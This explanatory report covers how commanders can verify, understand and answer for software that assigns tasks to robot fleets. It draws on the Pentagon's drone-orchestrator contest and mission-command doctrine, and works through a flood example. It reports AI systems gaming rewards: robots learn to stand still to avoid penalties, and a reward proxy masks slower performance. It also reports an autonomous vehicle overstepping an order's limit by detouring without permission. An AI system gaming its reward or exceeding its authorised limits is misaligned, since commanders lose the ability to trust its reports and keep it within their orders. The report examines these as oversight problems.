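# How Human Commanders Can Test, Understand and Answer for Autonomous Systems That Direct Other Robots

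## What a robot command system does and who commands it

A robot command system is software that divides the work of a mission among a group of robots. A person sets the goals, and the software assigns and schedules the robots' tasks, revising the plan as conditions change. Rescue services could use one to search a disaster area with more robots than they have pilots, and armed forces want one to direct mixed groups of drones, boats and ground vehicles. In both cases, the person in command hands over decisions that people used to make, but still has to answer for the results.

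In an invented example, a river floods a small town late in the afternoon. The rescue service has a boat, a drone and a ground vehicle, all uncrewed. It has to search a school where people may be trapped, take medicine to a clinic, and inspect the levee, the earth bank that keeps the rest of the river out.

The service could steer every robot by hand. Three trained pilots would each watch a video feed and work a set of controls, and somebody else would tell them where to go. People would make every choice, but this would require a lot of people. Ukrainian units operate drones one at a time, but other commanders cannot spare the troops to do the same, as Defense One pointed out in *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026).

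Or the service could write a fixed plan in advance that sends the boat to the school, the ground vehicle to the clinic and the drone to the levee. The robots might steer themselves around obstacles, so one person could launch all three. Some of the US Navy's earlier multi-robot events came close to this. According to Defense One, about a dozen autonomous boats performed very simple manoeuvres in one, SWARM, and another, LOCUST, relied on choreography. But if water covers the road to the clinic, the ground vehicle stops and can't deliver the medicine until a person rewrites the plan.

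An allocator is software that makes and revises the assignment on its own, often with a rule learned from data or simulation. With the road gone, it might give the medicine run to the boat and have the drone look over the school from the air until the boat is free. Nobody had to write this second plan, and perhaps nobody had even thought of it, which is both the attraction and the worry. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes research on the same idea, in which one person gives broad guidance to a supervisory program that then assigns roles across a team of underwater vehicles.

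### The chain from commander to robot

Two people (or two jobs, at least) and two kinds of machine stand between the goal and the work.

| Link | What this link decides | In the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Commander, a person | The mission, its priorities, and how much the allocator may settle alone | The head of the rescue effort puts the school first |
| Operator, a person | Whether to let an assignment run, pause it, or call the commander | A colleague follows all three robots on one screen |
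| Allocator, software | Which robot does which task, and when | Sends the boat to the school |
| Robot | How to carry out its own task | The boat picks a route around a sunken fence |

In a small team, one person may be both commander and operator. The two roles are still worth distinguishing, because the commander is accountable for the mission even while asleep, and the operator is the one who might notice during the night that the boat has turned the wrong way.

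Failures at different links can look the same to someone on the riverbank. If the medicine reaches the clinic two hours late, the commander may have ranked the clinic last, the operator may have missed a warning, the allocator may have picked the slower vehicle, or the boat may have got lost. Each failure needs a different repair, and a different person should probably answer for it.

### Mission command

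Armies have long given missions to people who will make decisions when the commander is not there to direct them. They call this practice mission command. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces it back about 150 years to the Prussian Army, which called it *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and NATO all say they use it today, though their practice differs considerably.

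The commander starts with a statement of intent. Under the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues rely on, it should briefly and clearly state the purpose of the operation, the method and the end state. For the flood, the statement might be: "Keep everyone in the town alive tonight. Search first, then supply. By dark, nobody is trapped in the school, the clinic has its medicine, and we know whether the levee will hold." In the orders that follow, the commander tells subordinates what to achieve and lets them decide how.

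Subordinates also need limits of authority, which define what they may decide alone and which events they must report or refer back. The rescue commander might let the allocator move robots between jobs freely but require it to call before abandoning the school search. Within those limits, a subordinate is expected to use initiative. Australian doctrine makes this a duty and calls it disciplined initiative. For example, a lieutenant who finds the bridge gone looks for another crossing that serves the same end instead of waiting for new orders.

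The same doctrine separates command from control. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and exercises them by making decisions and leading. Control is authority over only part of what subordinate organisations do. Under this doctrine, a commander who lets software choose the boat has delegated the decision but remains accountable for it. The law may add further duties.

Hepworth and colleagues report an earlier assessment of whether each of the usual principles of mission command carries over to a machine. The answer is no for mutual trust. A commander can gain confidence in a machine from its record, but the machine cannot trust the commander in return. The answer is "yes and no" for shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative, since software can follow a simple order well but can misread a broad one, especially in complicated surroundings. Risk acceptance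 gets a yes, on the ground that machines can quantify risk. That seems generous, because although an allocator can estimate the chance of losing the boat, the commander decided that the chance was worth taking.

Hepworth and colleagues would still build on mission command. They propose "meaningful human command", under which a machine acts on its own within the commander's intent. It would replace "meaningful human control", which they take to require direct human oversight and the ability to step in. One reason they give is that radio links fail, and an enemy will try to make them fail, so a scheme that depends on constant intervention breaks down when it is most needed. A flood that knocks out a town's phone mast can cause much the same problem. Their proposal cannot rely on the kind of history a commander has with a lieutenant, who have trained together and can question each other until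 both are satisfied. With an allocator, the commander has to rely on evidence instead.

The flood example leaves out some of what soldiers face. Hepworth and colleagues list an intent to harm, an opponent who thinks, and pressure to decide faster than that opponent. They also note that searching for disaster survivors resembles military surveillance, and that knowledge can pass between such fields with little change. But rules about the use of weapons have no bearing on the boat and the clinic.

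### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, is trying to buy such a system. On 13 January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings in technology from commercial firms, opened a contest for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) asked for technology that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for vehicles of any make. The contest offers up to $100 million in prizes and runs in "sprints", short rounds of increasing difficulty. A firm that fails a sprint is out, and those that perform go on to follow-on contracts.

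Breaking Defense reported in *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) that bids closed on 25 January, that firms had to be ready to start testing within ten days of selection, and that further rounds would follow over six months.

The stated ambition suggests that the winning software would be an allocator in the sense used here. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted troops to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language, which is close to intent plus limits of authority. The sample orders in the guidance to bidders require less. In one, quoted by Breaking Defense as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", the human has already chosen the craft. Another tells the vehicles to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a named line, which sets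 a limit but leaves no choice between vehicles. The software would have to allocate to meet the harder demand that it break a broad order into a plan for several types of vehicle, then adapt the plan as information arrives, without stopping to ask for help.

DIU's guidance also requires the software to work when the link comes and goes, and perhaps eventually with no access to remote computers at all. The software must show operators the true state of the link, "preventing false assumptions of control". In the flood, for example, an operator who sees the boat's icon moving across a map may believe that she can call the boat back, even though the link failed two minutes ago and the icon shows only an estimated position.

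Even a short demonstration can leave it unclear who decided what. The day after the contest opened, the Pentagon's research and engineering office released a video of an experiment in which one leader drone and three expendable followers struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator credited the leader drone with identifying what to hit. Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. The accounts may both be loosely true if the leader drone only found the targets the human had already marked. But they differ on whether the human or the drone made the mission's most serious decision, which was what to strike.

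#### Who would supply the parts

*OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, describes one successful bid that split the work among four firms. Applied Intuition, a defence contractor, would provide the interface and some of the digital commands. Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the pieces. Noda AI would provide the orchestration software that controls the drones, so the allocator, if there is one, is presumably part of that software. OpenAI's open-source language model would handle the commander's words.

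Sources differ on what the language model would do with those words. Two people familiar with the matter said that it would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, with no part in operating the swarm, in weapons or in targeting. But a graphic in the bid places OpenAI's software inside a box labelled "Orchestrator", between the human and the machines. An OpenAI spokesperson called the firm's involvement cursory and said that it had not submitted its own bid.

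Several people close to the contest told Bloomberg that generative AI should be used only for translation, not to control the drones. That is a sensible limit, but translation also involves choices. If the rescue commander says "get the school checked, then help the clinic", the translation has to specify whether "then" forbids loading the medicine before the search is over. If the language model gets this wrong, the system will carry out the wrong mission even if the allocator works perfectly.

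Anonymous sources have gradually named other entrants. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reports that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered. Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the department over military uses of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google's submission succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review. Such withdrawals matter for testing because, if one supplier's model replaces another's, earlier trials will have tested a different system.

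#### Where the contest stood in November 2026

Six months after bids closed would have been late July. On 19 November the department announced that the programme had advanced and promised to publish the contest's results at its completion, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). So there was still no public record of which systems had passed, or how well. ExecutiveGov, citing the same statement, reported that evaluators had tested the entries live and assessed whether each one reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different unmanned vehicles.

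The wording had also shifted a little, from "a battlefield commander's intent" in DIU's January text to a single operator directing a mixed fleet in the November statement. If the person who speaks the orders also watches the screen, the top two links of the chain have merged, at least for that moment. Because the software is meant for ordinary servicemembers without special training, a private could be giving orders to a dozen vehicles while a captain elsewhere answers for them.

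The officials in charge changed as well. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had by then placed DIU and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under a new office for unmanned systems, and on 30 September he announced Project Agincourt, a year-long effort to prepare a four-star command for autonomous warfare, according to Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Max Strasiser, the Navy SEAL who spoke for the orchestrator in November, is one of the project's two leaders.

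### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a robot command system by checking whether it meets its written specification. They validate it by checking whether the specification, and the system built to it, match what the commander wants.

An allocator can pass verification and fail validation, or the reverse. Suppose the specification for the flood reads "finish as many tasks as possible before dark". The allocator sends the robots to the clinic and the levee, which are quick, and leaves the school for the morning. It passes verification because it finished two tasks, and any other order would have finished one. The commander is still appalled, because the specification left out that the people in the school mattered most. Another allocator might please everyone in a trial but occasionally send the drone out with less battery than the written minimum. Validation by satisfied users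 would probably miss that, but a check against the specification should catch it.

The orchestrator contest, as far as the department has described it, leans towards validation. Workload and ease of integration matter to users, but they don't show a commander whether the software sends the right vehicle to the right place. Strasiser and Owen West, who lead Project Agincourt, take a similar view of autonomous systems in general. In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", and that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which ones grow.

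A commander has reason to ask early for both paper analysis and field testing. Distrusting paper analysis is sensible, but evidence from combat comes after some commander has already delegated, and a few exercises may never produce the rare situation in which an allocator oversteps a limit.

Before the robots leave the depot, the head of the flood rescue needs evidence that the allocator makes sound assignments in floods like this one, including when the radio fails. Once they are out, she needs to be able to find out why it made a particular decision, such as turning the boat away from the school and towards the clinic, soon enough to object. She also needs to know in advance how responsibility is divided among herself, the operator, the agency that bought the system and the firms that built it. In the bid that Bloomberg described, four firms were involved in getting the commander's spoken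 orders to the vehicles.

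## How a learned allocator assigns tasks

To judge an allocator's assignments, a commander needs some idea of what a good assignment is and how the software arrives at one. Anyone can work out the best way to assign three tasks to three robots by hand, but when there are twenty robots and the tasks depend on each other, even a computer may not find the best assignment in time. Some engineers therefore train software to produce a good assignment quickly, without proof that it is the best.

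### The formal problem

Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CE-MRS*, give a general statement of the problem. A planning program receives four pieces of data:

- a matrix of robot traits, with one number for each robot and trait, such as how much the drone can carry (zero if it cannot carry anything)
- a list of the robots' speeds
- a network of tasks, in which an arrow from one task to another means that the robots must finish the first before they start the second
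- a matrix of the traits that each task requires.

The program returns an assignment matrix, a schedule and a set of motion plans. The assignment matrix has a row for each task and a column for each robot, with a 1 where the robot is assigned the task and a 0 otherwise. The schedule gives each task a start and end time, and the motion plans give the robots' routes. A plan is infeasible if it assigns a robot a task for which it lacks the traits, breaks the required order, or needs a route that does not exist.

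Many feasible plans usually remain, so the program needs an objective to choose between them. It might minimize total travel time or the makespan, the time until the last robot finishes.

*A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) sorts allocation problems by whether each robot can do only one task at a time or some can do several, whether each task needs exactly one robot or some need more, and whether the planner has enough information to plan ahead or only to assign one round of tasks. In the simplest class, each robot does one task at a time, each task needs one robot, and the planner assigns a single round.

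Their taxonomy assumes that tasks are independent, so it leaves out missions in which one job must come before another. Korsah, Stentz and Dias (2013), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation*, extended it to tasks that affect each other. Sims (2022) lists the extended taxonomy's four degrees of dependence. In the flood, the value of sending the boat to the clinic might not depend on any other task. It might depend on the boat's own earlier errands, because they determine where it starts, or on another robot's schedule, if the ground vehicle has to open a gate first. In the most complex case, it depends on how the planner divides up the job, for example whether "supply the clinic" means one delivery or three.

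### The flood worked by hand

The flood in its plainest form belongs to the simplest class. Suppose these are the minutes that each robot needs to reach each place:

| | School | Clinic | Levee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Drone | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Ground vehicle | 25 | 18 | 20 |

Write *c*ᵢⱼ for the minutes robot *i* needs to reach task *j*, and let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if robot *i* gets task *j* and 0 if it does not. The planner has to choose the *x*ᵢⱼ that minimise

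Σᵢ Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

while every robot gets exactly one task and every task gets exactly one robot. Gerkey and Matarić write the same problem with utilities to maximise and a priority weight on each task. Here all three tasks weigh the same, and there are only six possibilities:

| School | Clinic | Levee | Total minutes | Last arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | Ground vehicle | Drone | 12 + 18 + 12 = **42** | 18 |
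| Boat | Drone | Ground vehicle | 12 + 15 + 20 = 47 | 20 |
| Drone | Boat | Ground vehicle | 10 + 20 + 20 = 50 | 20 |
| Ground vehicle | Boat | Drone | 25 + 20 + 12 = 57 | 25 |
| Drone | Ground vehicle | Boat | 10 + 18 + 30 = 58 | 30 |
| Ground vehicle | Drone | Boat | 25 + 15 + 30 = 70 | 30 |

Sending the boat to the school, the drone to the levee and the ground vehicle to the clinic gives the smallest total, 42 minutes. That assignment also has the earliest last arrival, though in other problems the assignment with the smallest total may not.

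Engineers call an assignment method greedy if it takes the best available match at each step and never goes back. In the first table, a greedy method starts by sending the drone to the school, because that 10-minute trip is the shortest. The best match left is the ground vehicle to the clinic, which leaves the boat with the 30-minute trip to the levee. The three trips total 58 minutes, 16 more than the best assignment.

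### Exact methods and auctions

There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten tasks to ten robots, one each, and listing every assignment soon becomes impractical as the numbers grow. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one assignment without listing them all. The problem gets hard when tasks need several robots at once or must be done in a certain order.

Engineers can still write such a problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver then searches for the best plan and proves that no better one exists. The time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and a rescue commander can't wait an hour for a new plan when a road becomes impassable. In *SADCHER* (Bichler, Matoses Gimenez and Alonso-Mora, 2025), a solver took 76 seconds on average, and 12 minutes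 in the worst case, to solve problems with three robots and eight tasks. When allowed an hour for each larger problem, it found no solutions beyond seven robots and ten tasks.

An auction spreads the calculation across the robots. Software on each robot computes a bid, such as travel time, for each task the robot could do, and the lowest bid wins. In the flood, the boat bids 12 for the school and the drone bids 10, so the drone wins. The boat then bids 20 for the clinic and loses to the ground vehicle's 18, which leaves it with the levee. This simple auction results in the same 58 minutes as the greedy method. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) presents a more elaborate auction designed to approach the smallest total. Auctions don't need a central computer, but the robots must exchange messages, sometimes over several rounds.

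### Learning a policy by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program makes decisions in a simulator, receives a score for the outcome, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring decisions more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that maps the situation to an assignment. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for teams of uncrewed boats. Some tasks needed one boat, some needed several together, and some involved carrying cargo between two points. New tasks appeared during the mission. Storms slowed the boats and cut their communications, and the policy had no information about where the storms were.

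When a boat is free, its software first collects an observation: the boat's own capabilities, the positions of open tasks and of the other boats it can receive messages from, and what each task still lacks. It also estimates travel times, assuming calm weather.

A neural network, which is a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights, turns the observation into a probability for each open task. Lin and colleagues put gates at the network's input that can scale down parts of the observation, so that bad time estimates do less damage. Later layers compare the boat with its teammates and then with the tasks. These comparisons allow a boat to leave a task to a better-placed teammate, or to go and help a teammate that is waiting for a partner.

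The software then uses these probabilities to assign a task. In training, it draws a task at random according to the probabilities, so it sometimes tries an unlikely one. In use, it picks the task with the highest probability. Each boat runs its own copy of the policy, so no single machine is the allocator in this design.

The allocator receives a single reward when the simulated mission ends. The reward is the negative of the time taken, with further deductions for unfinished tasks and for sending a task more capability than it needed. Lin and colleagues gave no earlier rewards, to discourage choices that look good only at the moment they are made.

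For the update, the training program runs the same mission several times and compares each run with the average. It changes the weights in the direction

E[ Σₖ ∇ log π(*a*ₖ | *o*ₖ) × (*R* − *b*) ]

where π(*a*ₖ | *o*ₖ) is the probability of choosing task *a*ₖ after observation *o*ₖ, *R* is the reward for the run and *b* is the average reward. E stands for the average over many runs, and ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that raises the quantity after it fastest. If a run beats the average, every choice made in it becomes more likely. If it falls short, every choice becomes less likely.

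Suppose two training runs of the flood are scored by minus the minutes until the last arrival. One run finds the best assignment and scores −18, and the other follows the greedy assignment and scores −30. The average is −24, so the update makes the choices in the first run more likely and those in the second less likely, each with a strength of 6. This raises the probability of sending the boat to the school and lowers the probability of sending the drone there. The ground vehicle went to the clinic both times, so the two changes to that choice cancel out if it started from the same observation. These small changes, repeated over thousands of missions (Lin and colleagues used 5,000), produce the policy, and nobody writes down a reason for any of them.

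### How good the learned assignments are

Lin and colleagues tested their policy in 18 combinations of fleet size, number of tasks and task mix, with 100 simulated missions for each. They compared it with two greedy methods, an auction and the Hungarian algorithm, and the learned policy had the shortest average makespan in every combination. In one combination with 12 boats and 50 tasks, it averaged 75.9 time steps, against 85.8 for the best of the other methods. With 100 boats and 400 tasks, it averaged 87.3 against 91.4. Individual missions in that larger test varied by about 25 steps, so that result is fairly weak evidence of an advantage.

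The Hungarian algorithm did worst in the test with 12 boats, at 109 steps. It solves each round of assignment exactly, but its time estimates ignored the storms, and a boat that could not contact the central planner got no orders.

Those comparisons rank the methods but don't show how far any of them was from the best possible plan. Researchers can measure that gap only on problems small enough to solve exactly, so *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm* limited its extensive tests to 20 robots.

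Bichler and colleagues solved 250,000 small problems exactly and trained a network to copy the solutions. The network scores each pairing of robot and task, and a separate matching step picks the assignments, making sure that the robots sent to a task have all the skills it needs. On 500 problems with three robots and eight tasks, its schedules took on average 6.8% longer to complete than the best possible, and each decision took 22 milliseconds. Trying ten variations and keeping the best reduced the gap to 3.8%. The gap for a greedy method was 20.4%.

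An earlier policy trained by reinforcement learning was 21.5% off, slightly worse than the greedy method, but only 10.8% off when given ten tries. The comparison may be a little unfair to the policy, because Bichler and colleagues had to adapt it to problems in which some tasks must come before others.

Rubio, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Task and Path Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Teams using Multi-Agent PPO*, used reinforcement learning for teams of three simulated robots exploring a planet. With five targets, the team reached all of them in 99% of trials and scored 86% of the optimum for speed. With seven targets, the figures fell to 91% and 73%. The speed score is based on the steps left before a 128-step cut-off, so it understates how much slower the team is than the optimum. For example, if the best plan takes 28 steps, it leaves 100. A policy that scores 86%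 leaves 86, which means it takes 42 steps, 50% more than the best plan.

More informative results exist for easier problems. *Multi-Robot Multi-Queue Control via Exhaustive Assignment Actor-Critic Learning* (2026) reports a learned policy that came very close to the optimum in five cases, three of them small and two with a simplifying symmetry. For a problem like directing a hundred boats in a storm, a commander can learn only that one imperfect method beat some others.

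### Language models as allocators

Large language models can also assign tasks directly, without training on the particular fleet. *DynaHMRC* (2026) uses them to coordinate teams of two to four types of robot, including drones and mobile robots with arms. As teams became larger and more mixed, success rates fell steeply for methods without language models, sometimes to zero, but stayed steadier for methods with them. Evidence for teams with four robot types is limited, since they were tested in only nine trials. Success rates also do not measure how much time a better plan would have saved.

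Language models can also produce code that does not run. *Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation* (2025) describes a repeat test of SMART-LLM, an earlier system in which the model writes code for the robots. Code that would not execute lowered the success rate, and SMART-LLM responded by restarting the whole process, beginning with dividing up the job. Checks between the steps and more selective retries made the output more reliable.

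### Where errors enter, and which ones show

An allocator can work as designed and still send the wrong robot, for example because its data are wrong. Schneider and colleagues treat a plan as optimal only for the specification that people supplied, which may contain errors such as a wrong robot speed. Gerkey and Matarić write that estimates will always be inexact because sensors are noisy and conditions change.

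Suppose debris slows the boat's trip to the school to 25 minutes, but the table still lists 12. The allocator sends the boat there, and the true total is 55 minutes. Sending the drone to the school, the boat to the clinic and the ground vehicle to the levee would have taken 50. The commander can notice this error because the boat arrives 13 minutes late. An overestimate can go unnoticed. If the drone could reach the clinic in 5 minutes but the table lists 15, the best plan would send it there and take 37 minutes in total. The allocator sends it to the levee instead, all three robots arrive on time, and nobody learns that the table was wrong.

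#### A reward that stands in badly for the goal

Designers can't put a goal like "save the town" into a simulator, so they reward something they can count. When Rubio and colleagues penalized their robots for time and movement from the start of training, the robots could learn to stand still to keep the penalties down. This failure is easy to see, and the researchers fixed it by training the robots to reach targets first and adding the penalties later.

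A subtler bias remained. The finished policies came closer to the optimum for saving movement (92% with five targets) than for speed (86%), because of how Rubio and colleagues had weighted the rewards. They could see this because they had scored the two separately. An operator who saw only the reward would have seen a high score even though the fleet was slower than it could have been.

Even a carefully built score can hide differences that matter to a commander. Gerkey and Matarić define a robot's utility for a task as expected quality minus expected cost. In their example, a robot with quality 20 and cost 10 ties with one that has quality 15 and cost 5. If the task is searching a school, a commander would probably want the better search. Gerkey and Matarić warn that leaving relevant factors out of the calculation can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic". Rewriting the objective to fit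 the commander's intent is therefore a separate task.

#### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those in which it is used. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* (Garces, Castro and colleagues, 2026) lists what can change for an allocator: when requests arrive, how often each kind of task comes up, which robots are available, how easy it is to travel, and how the organisation works. A policy can also cause its own shift. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that when a robot learns from human demonstrations, its small errors can add up until it is in a situation the human never encountered.

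A change in fleet size can be enough to make a learned policy do worse than a simpler method. Bichler and colleagues trained their policy on three robots and then tested it on twenty. With more than about 70 tasks, the greedy method beat every learned one, probably because large teams need different strategies from small ones. Lin and colleagues trained their boat policy on fleets of up to 30, and it still outperformed the other methods with 100 boats. So a commander can't assume that a policy will either fail or keep working well outside its training range.

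A policy gives no warning when this happens. The network produces a probability for every task whatever the input, and one is always the highest. Bichler and colleagues could see the decline only because they also ran a simpler method on the same problems.

Forecasts are easier to check. Garces and colleagues built a planner for hospital robots that predicts future requests, simulates the outcome of each possible assignment, and picks the most promising. Every five minutes it compares its predicted requests with those that came in, and gives less weight to forecasts that have been wrong. On busy days, this adjustment alone made no real difference to the average wait, which was 49.4 seconds with it and 49.3 without it. Letting the planner reassign jobs that no robot had started cut the wait to 46.8 seconds, and combining the two cut it to 46.0. Detecting a bad forecast is of limited use if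 the planner can't change the assignments it based on that forecast.

#### Misread language

If a language model mistranslates a commander's order into code that won't run, the failure is obvious, but a valid order with the wrong meaning produces no error. For example, "check the school" could mean flying past to take pictures or looking for people in every room. If the commander wanted the rooms searched and the model chooses the fly-past, the drone can finish in a few minutes, and the software will record the task as complete with people still inside.

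#### Choices that are sensible alone

In the greedy plan for the flood, the drone goes to the school because it can get there fastest, and the ground vehicle goes to the clinic because it can get there faster than the boat. The boat goes to the levee, the only site left. Each choice has a good reason, but the plan is 16 minutes worse than the best one. An operator who checked the choices one at a time would approve all three, so a useful explanation has to compare whole plans.

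Garces and colleagues simulated six monitoring robots and three delivery robots on four floors of a Boston hospital, using more than 93,000 real nursing requests. They compared eight ways of assigning the work. Six completed every request and the other two turned away 28, but the waits differed. On a typical day among the busiest, the planner that looked ahead cut the 95th-percentile wait, which only one request in twenty exceeded, by about 10%. The researchers attribute this to avoiding assignments that were feasible when made but caused bottlenecks later. A record of completed tasks would not show those bottlenecks.

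## Turning a commander's intent into limits the system can follow

"Search first, then supply" is clear enough for a lieutenant, but an allocator can't act on it until somebody turns it into numbers and conditions. In the flood, somebody has to decide how long the clinic may wait so that the school gets help sooner, which risks the boat may never take, and what the robots do if the phone mast fails. These are decisions about the mission, and if the commander doesn't make them, a programmer or a language model will, probably without her knowing.

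### What a usable order contains

| Part of the order | What it does | In the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Objective with weights | Ranks the plans that are allowed | Keep travel times short, and count the school's time more heavily |
| Hard constraints | Rule a plan out, however well it scores | No robot goes near the weir |
| Reporting thresholds | Trigger a message while the work goes on | Report any arrival more than five minutes late |
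| Conditions for referring back | Make the system wait for a decision | Ask before abandoning the school search |
| Lost-link behaviour | Applies when nobody can answer | Finish the search under way and start nothing new |

A limit set as a weight only lowers the score of plans that break it, so the system can still choose such a plan if it saves enough elsewhere. A hard constraint rules those plans out entirely. But if a boat's engine fails, there may be no plan left that satisfies every constraint, and the system then has to refer the decision back to the commander.

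Reporting and referring back are easy to confuse in ordinary speech. A robot that reports keeps working, while one that refers back waits for an answer. "Let me know if you have to leave the school" could mean either.

### How much the school counts

With all three places counting equally, the best plan sent the boat to the school, the ground vehicle to the clinic and the drone to the levee, for a total of 42 minutes. To put the school first, multiply its travel time by a weight *w*. That plan now costs

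12*w* + 18 + 12 = 12*w* + 30.

The drone can reach the school two minutes sooner than the boat. The best plan that sends it there gives the clinic to the boat and the levee to the ground vehicle, and costs

10*w* + 20 + 20 = 10*w* + 40.

The drone's plan is cheaper when 12*w* + 30 is greater than 10*w* + 40, which means when *w* is greater than 5. (Sending the ground vehicle to the school costs at least 25*w* + 32, so it never wins.)

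| Weight on the school | Boat to the school | Drone to the school |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **42** | 50 |
| 3 | **66** | 70 |
| 5 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 150 | **140** |

"School first" means that *w* is more than 1, but doesn't specify whether the commander wants it above or below 5. An engineer who enters 3 sends the boat and one who enters 10 sends the drone, and both can claim to have followed the order. A huge weight is no safer, because at 1,000 the system would accept a delay of more than sixteen hours somewhere else to save one minute at the school.

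Few commanders could say what *w* should be, but most could say whether reaching the school two minutes sooner is worth a further delay of two minutes at the clinic and eight at the levee. The software can calculate that the choice between the two plans changes at *w* = 5, and it needs to put the question to the commander only if the commander's value could plausibly be either above or below that.

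She may also reply that the question misses the point, because the drone can photograph the school but can't carry anyone out of it. No weight can express that, so it has to be a hard constraint that the vehicle sent to the school must be able to carry people. The boat is then the better choice at every value of *w*, and there is no need to argue about the number.

### The back-brief

Soldiers use back-briefs to catch misunderstandings before they cause harm. A subordinate who has just received orders tells the commander what they are and how he intends to carry them out. Hepworth and colleagues want robots to do the same, by acknowledging the intent and presenting their first plans and counterplans. Devitt (2023), in an earlier chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, draws on the historian Martin van Creveld's list of the functions of command, which includes checking that recipients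 have received and understood their orders.

If the system answers "School first, understood", the commander learns only that it received the order, because software can repeat an order perfectly and still have misread it. A more useful back-brief describes consequences, so that the commander can object to any of them: "The boat reaches the school in 12 minutes. The drone could be there in 10, but that would delay work at the levee by 8 minutes. If I lose contact, I will finish the search and start nothing new."

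The software should generate the back-brief from the weights and constraints the allocator will use. If a language model writes it from the commander's original words instead, the back-brief may be right while the specification is wrong.

### A detour without permission

Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional evacuation that includes a back-brief. A soldier badly wounded by a munition needs surgery at once, but the threat to aircraft rules out a flight. The commander instead uses an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes: one fast and exposed, one partly covered, and one slow and well hidden. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed.

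The order also sets limits. The vehicle must report back immediately if its exposure to detection rises above normal. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, the vehicle must "notify me with a recommendation". The vehicle confirms the mission, the route and the main constraints in a back-brief, then sets off.

The track is drier than expected, and the vehicle raises dust that could give it away. It slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and sends a short message to the commander, who agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle sends another message, which does not get through, and takes the detour straight away. The commander receives the notification when the vehicle is partway round, and approves.

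Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, and there is a good case for that. The commander wanted the soldier alive, the vehicle hidden and the delay short. Waiting in a radio dead zone would have served none of those aims. On a one-hour journey, the detour would exceed the limit by about 70 seconds, and a human driver who stopped to wait for permission would have to justify stopping.

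But disciplined initiative has to stay within the commander's limits, and Hepworth and colleagues concede that the detour was "originally unapproved" and that the vehicle exceeded its risk threshold. Although the later approval shows that the commander was happy with the choice, it doesn't show that the vehicle had the authority to make it. The detour was also half finished by then, so calling the vehicle back would have made little sense.

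Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the order. "Notify me" could mean that the vehicle had to send a message and carry on, in which case its only failure was that the message arrived late. "With a recommendation" suggests that the commander meant to make the decision. Hepworth and colleagues take the second reading, under which the vehicle broke a limit, since they describe it as seeking guidance for actions outside its approved limits.

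It is also unclear whether the 7% includes the time already lost to the dust. If it doesn't, the journey could be 10% longer than planned, twice the limit. However, the limit as worded may not apply to the dust delay, because slowing down is not leaving the route.

The detour was probably the right decision, but it broke a limit. The rule behind the detour should worry a commander more. When the vehicle lost contact, it relaxed its constraints to pursue the intent, and the vignette gives no cap on how far it could relax them. The same rule might permit a 40% detour or a route through a village. It would also let an enemy loosen the vehicle's limits by jamming its radio.

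One more sentence in the order would have helped: "If you cannot reach me within a minute, you may add up to 10% on a covered route; beyond that, return to the last place where you had a link." The vehicle would then have had the authority to make the same detour, provided the 10% covered the whole delay. The back-brief was the time to notice the omission.

### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes writing such sentences well before the mission. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. An advance control directive would do the same for an autonomous system that will be out of contact for a stated period. One of her less controversial examples is a robot that enters a tunnel to find and help trapped miners.

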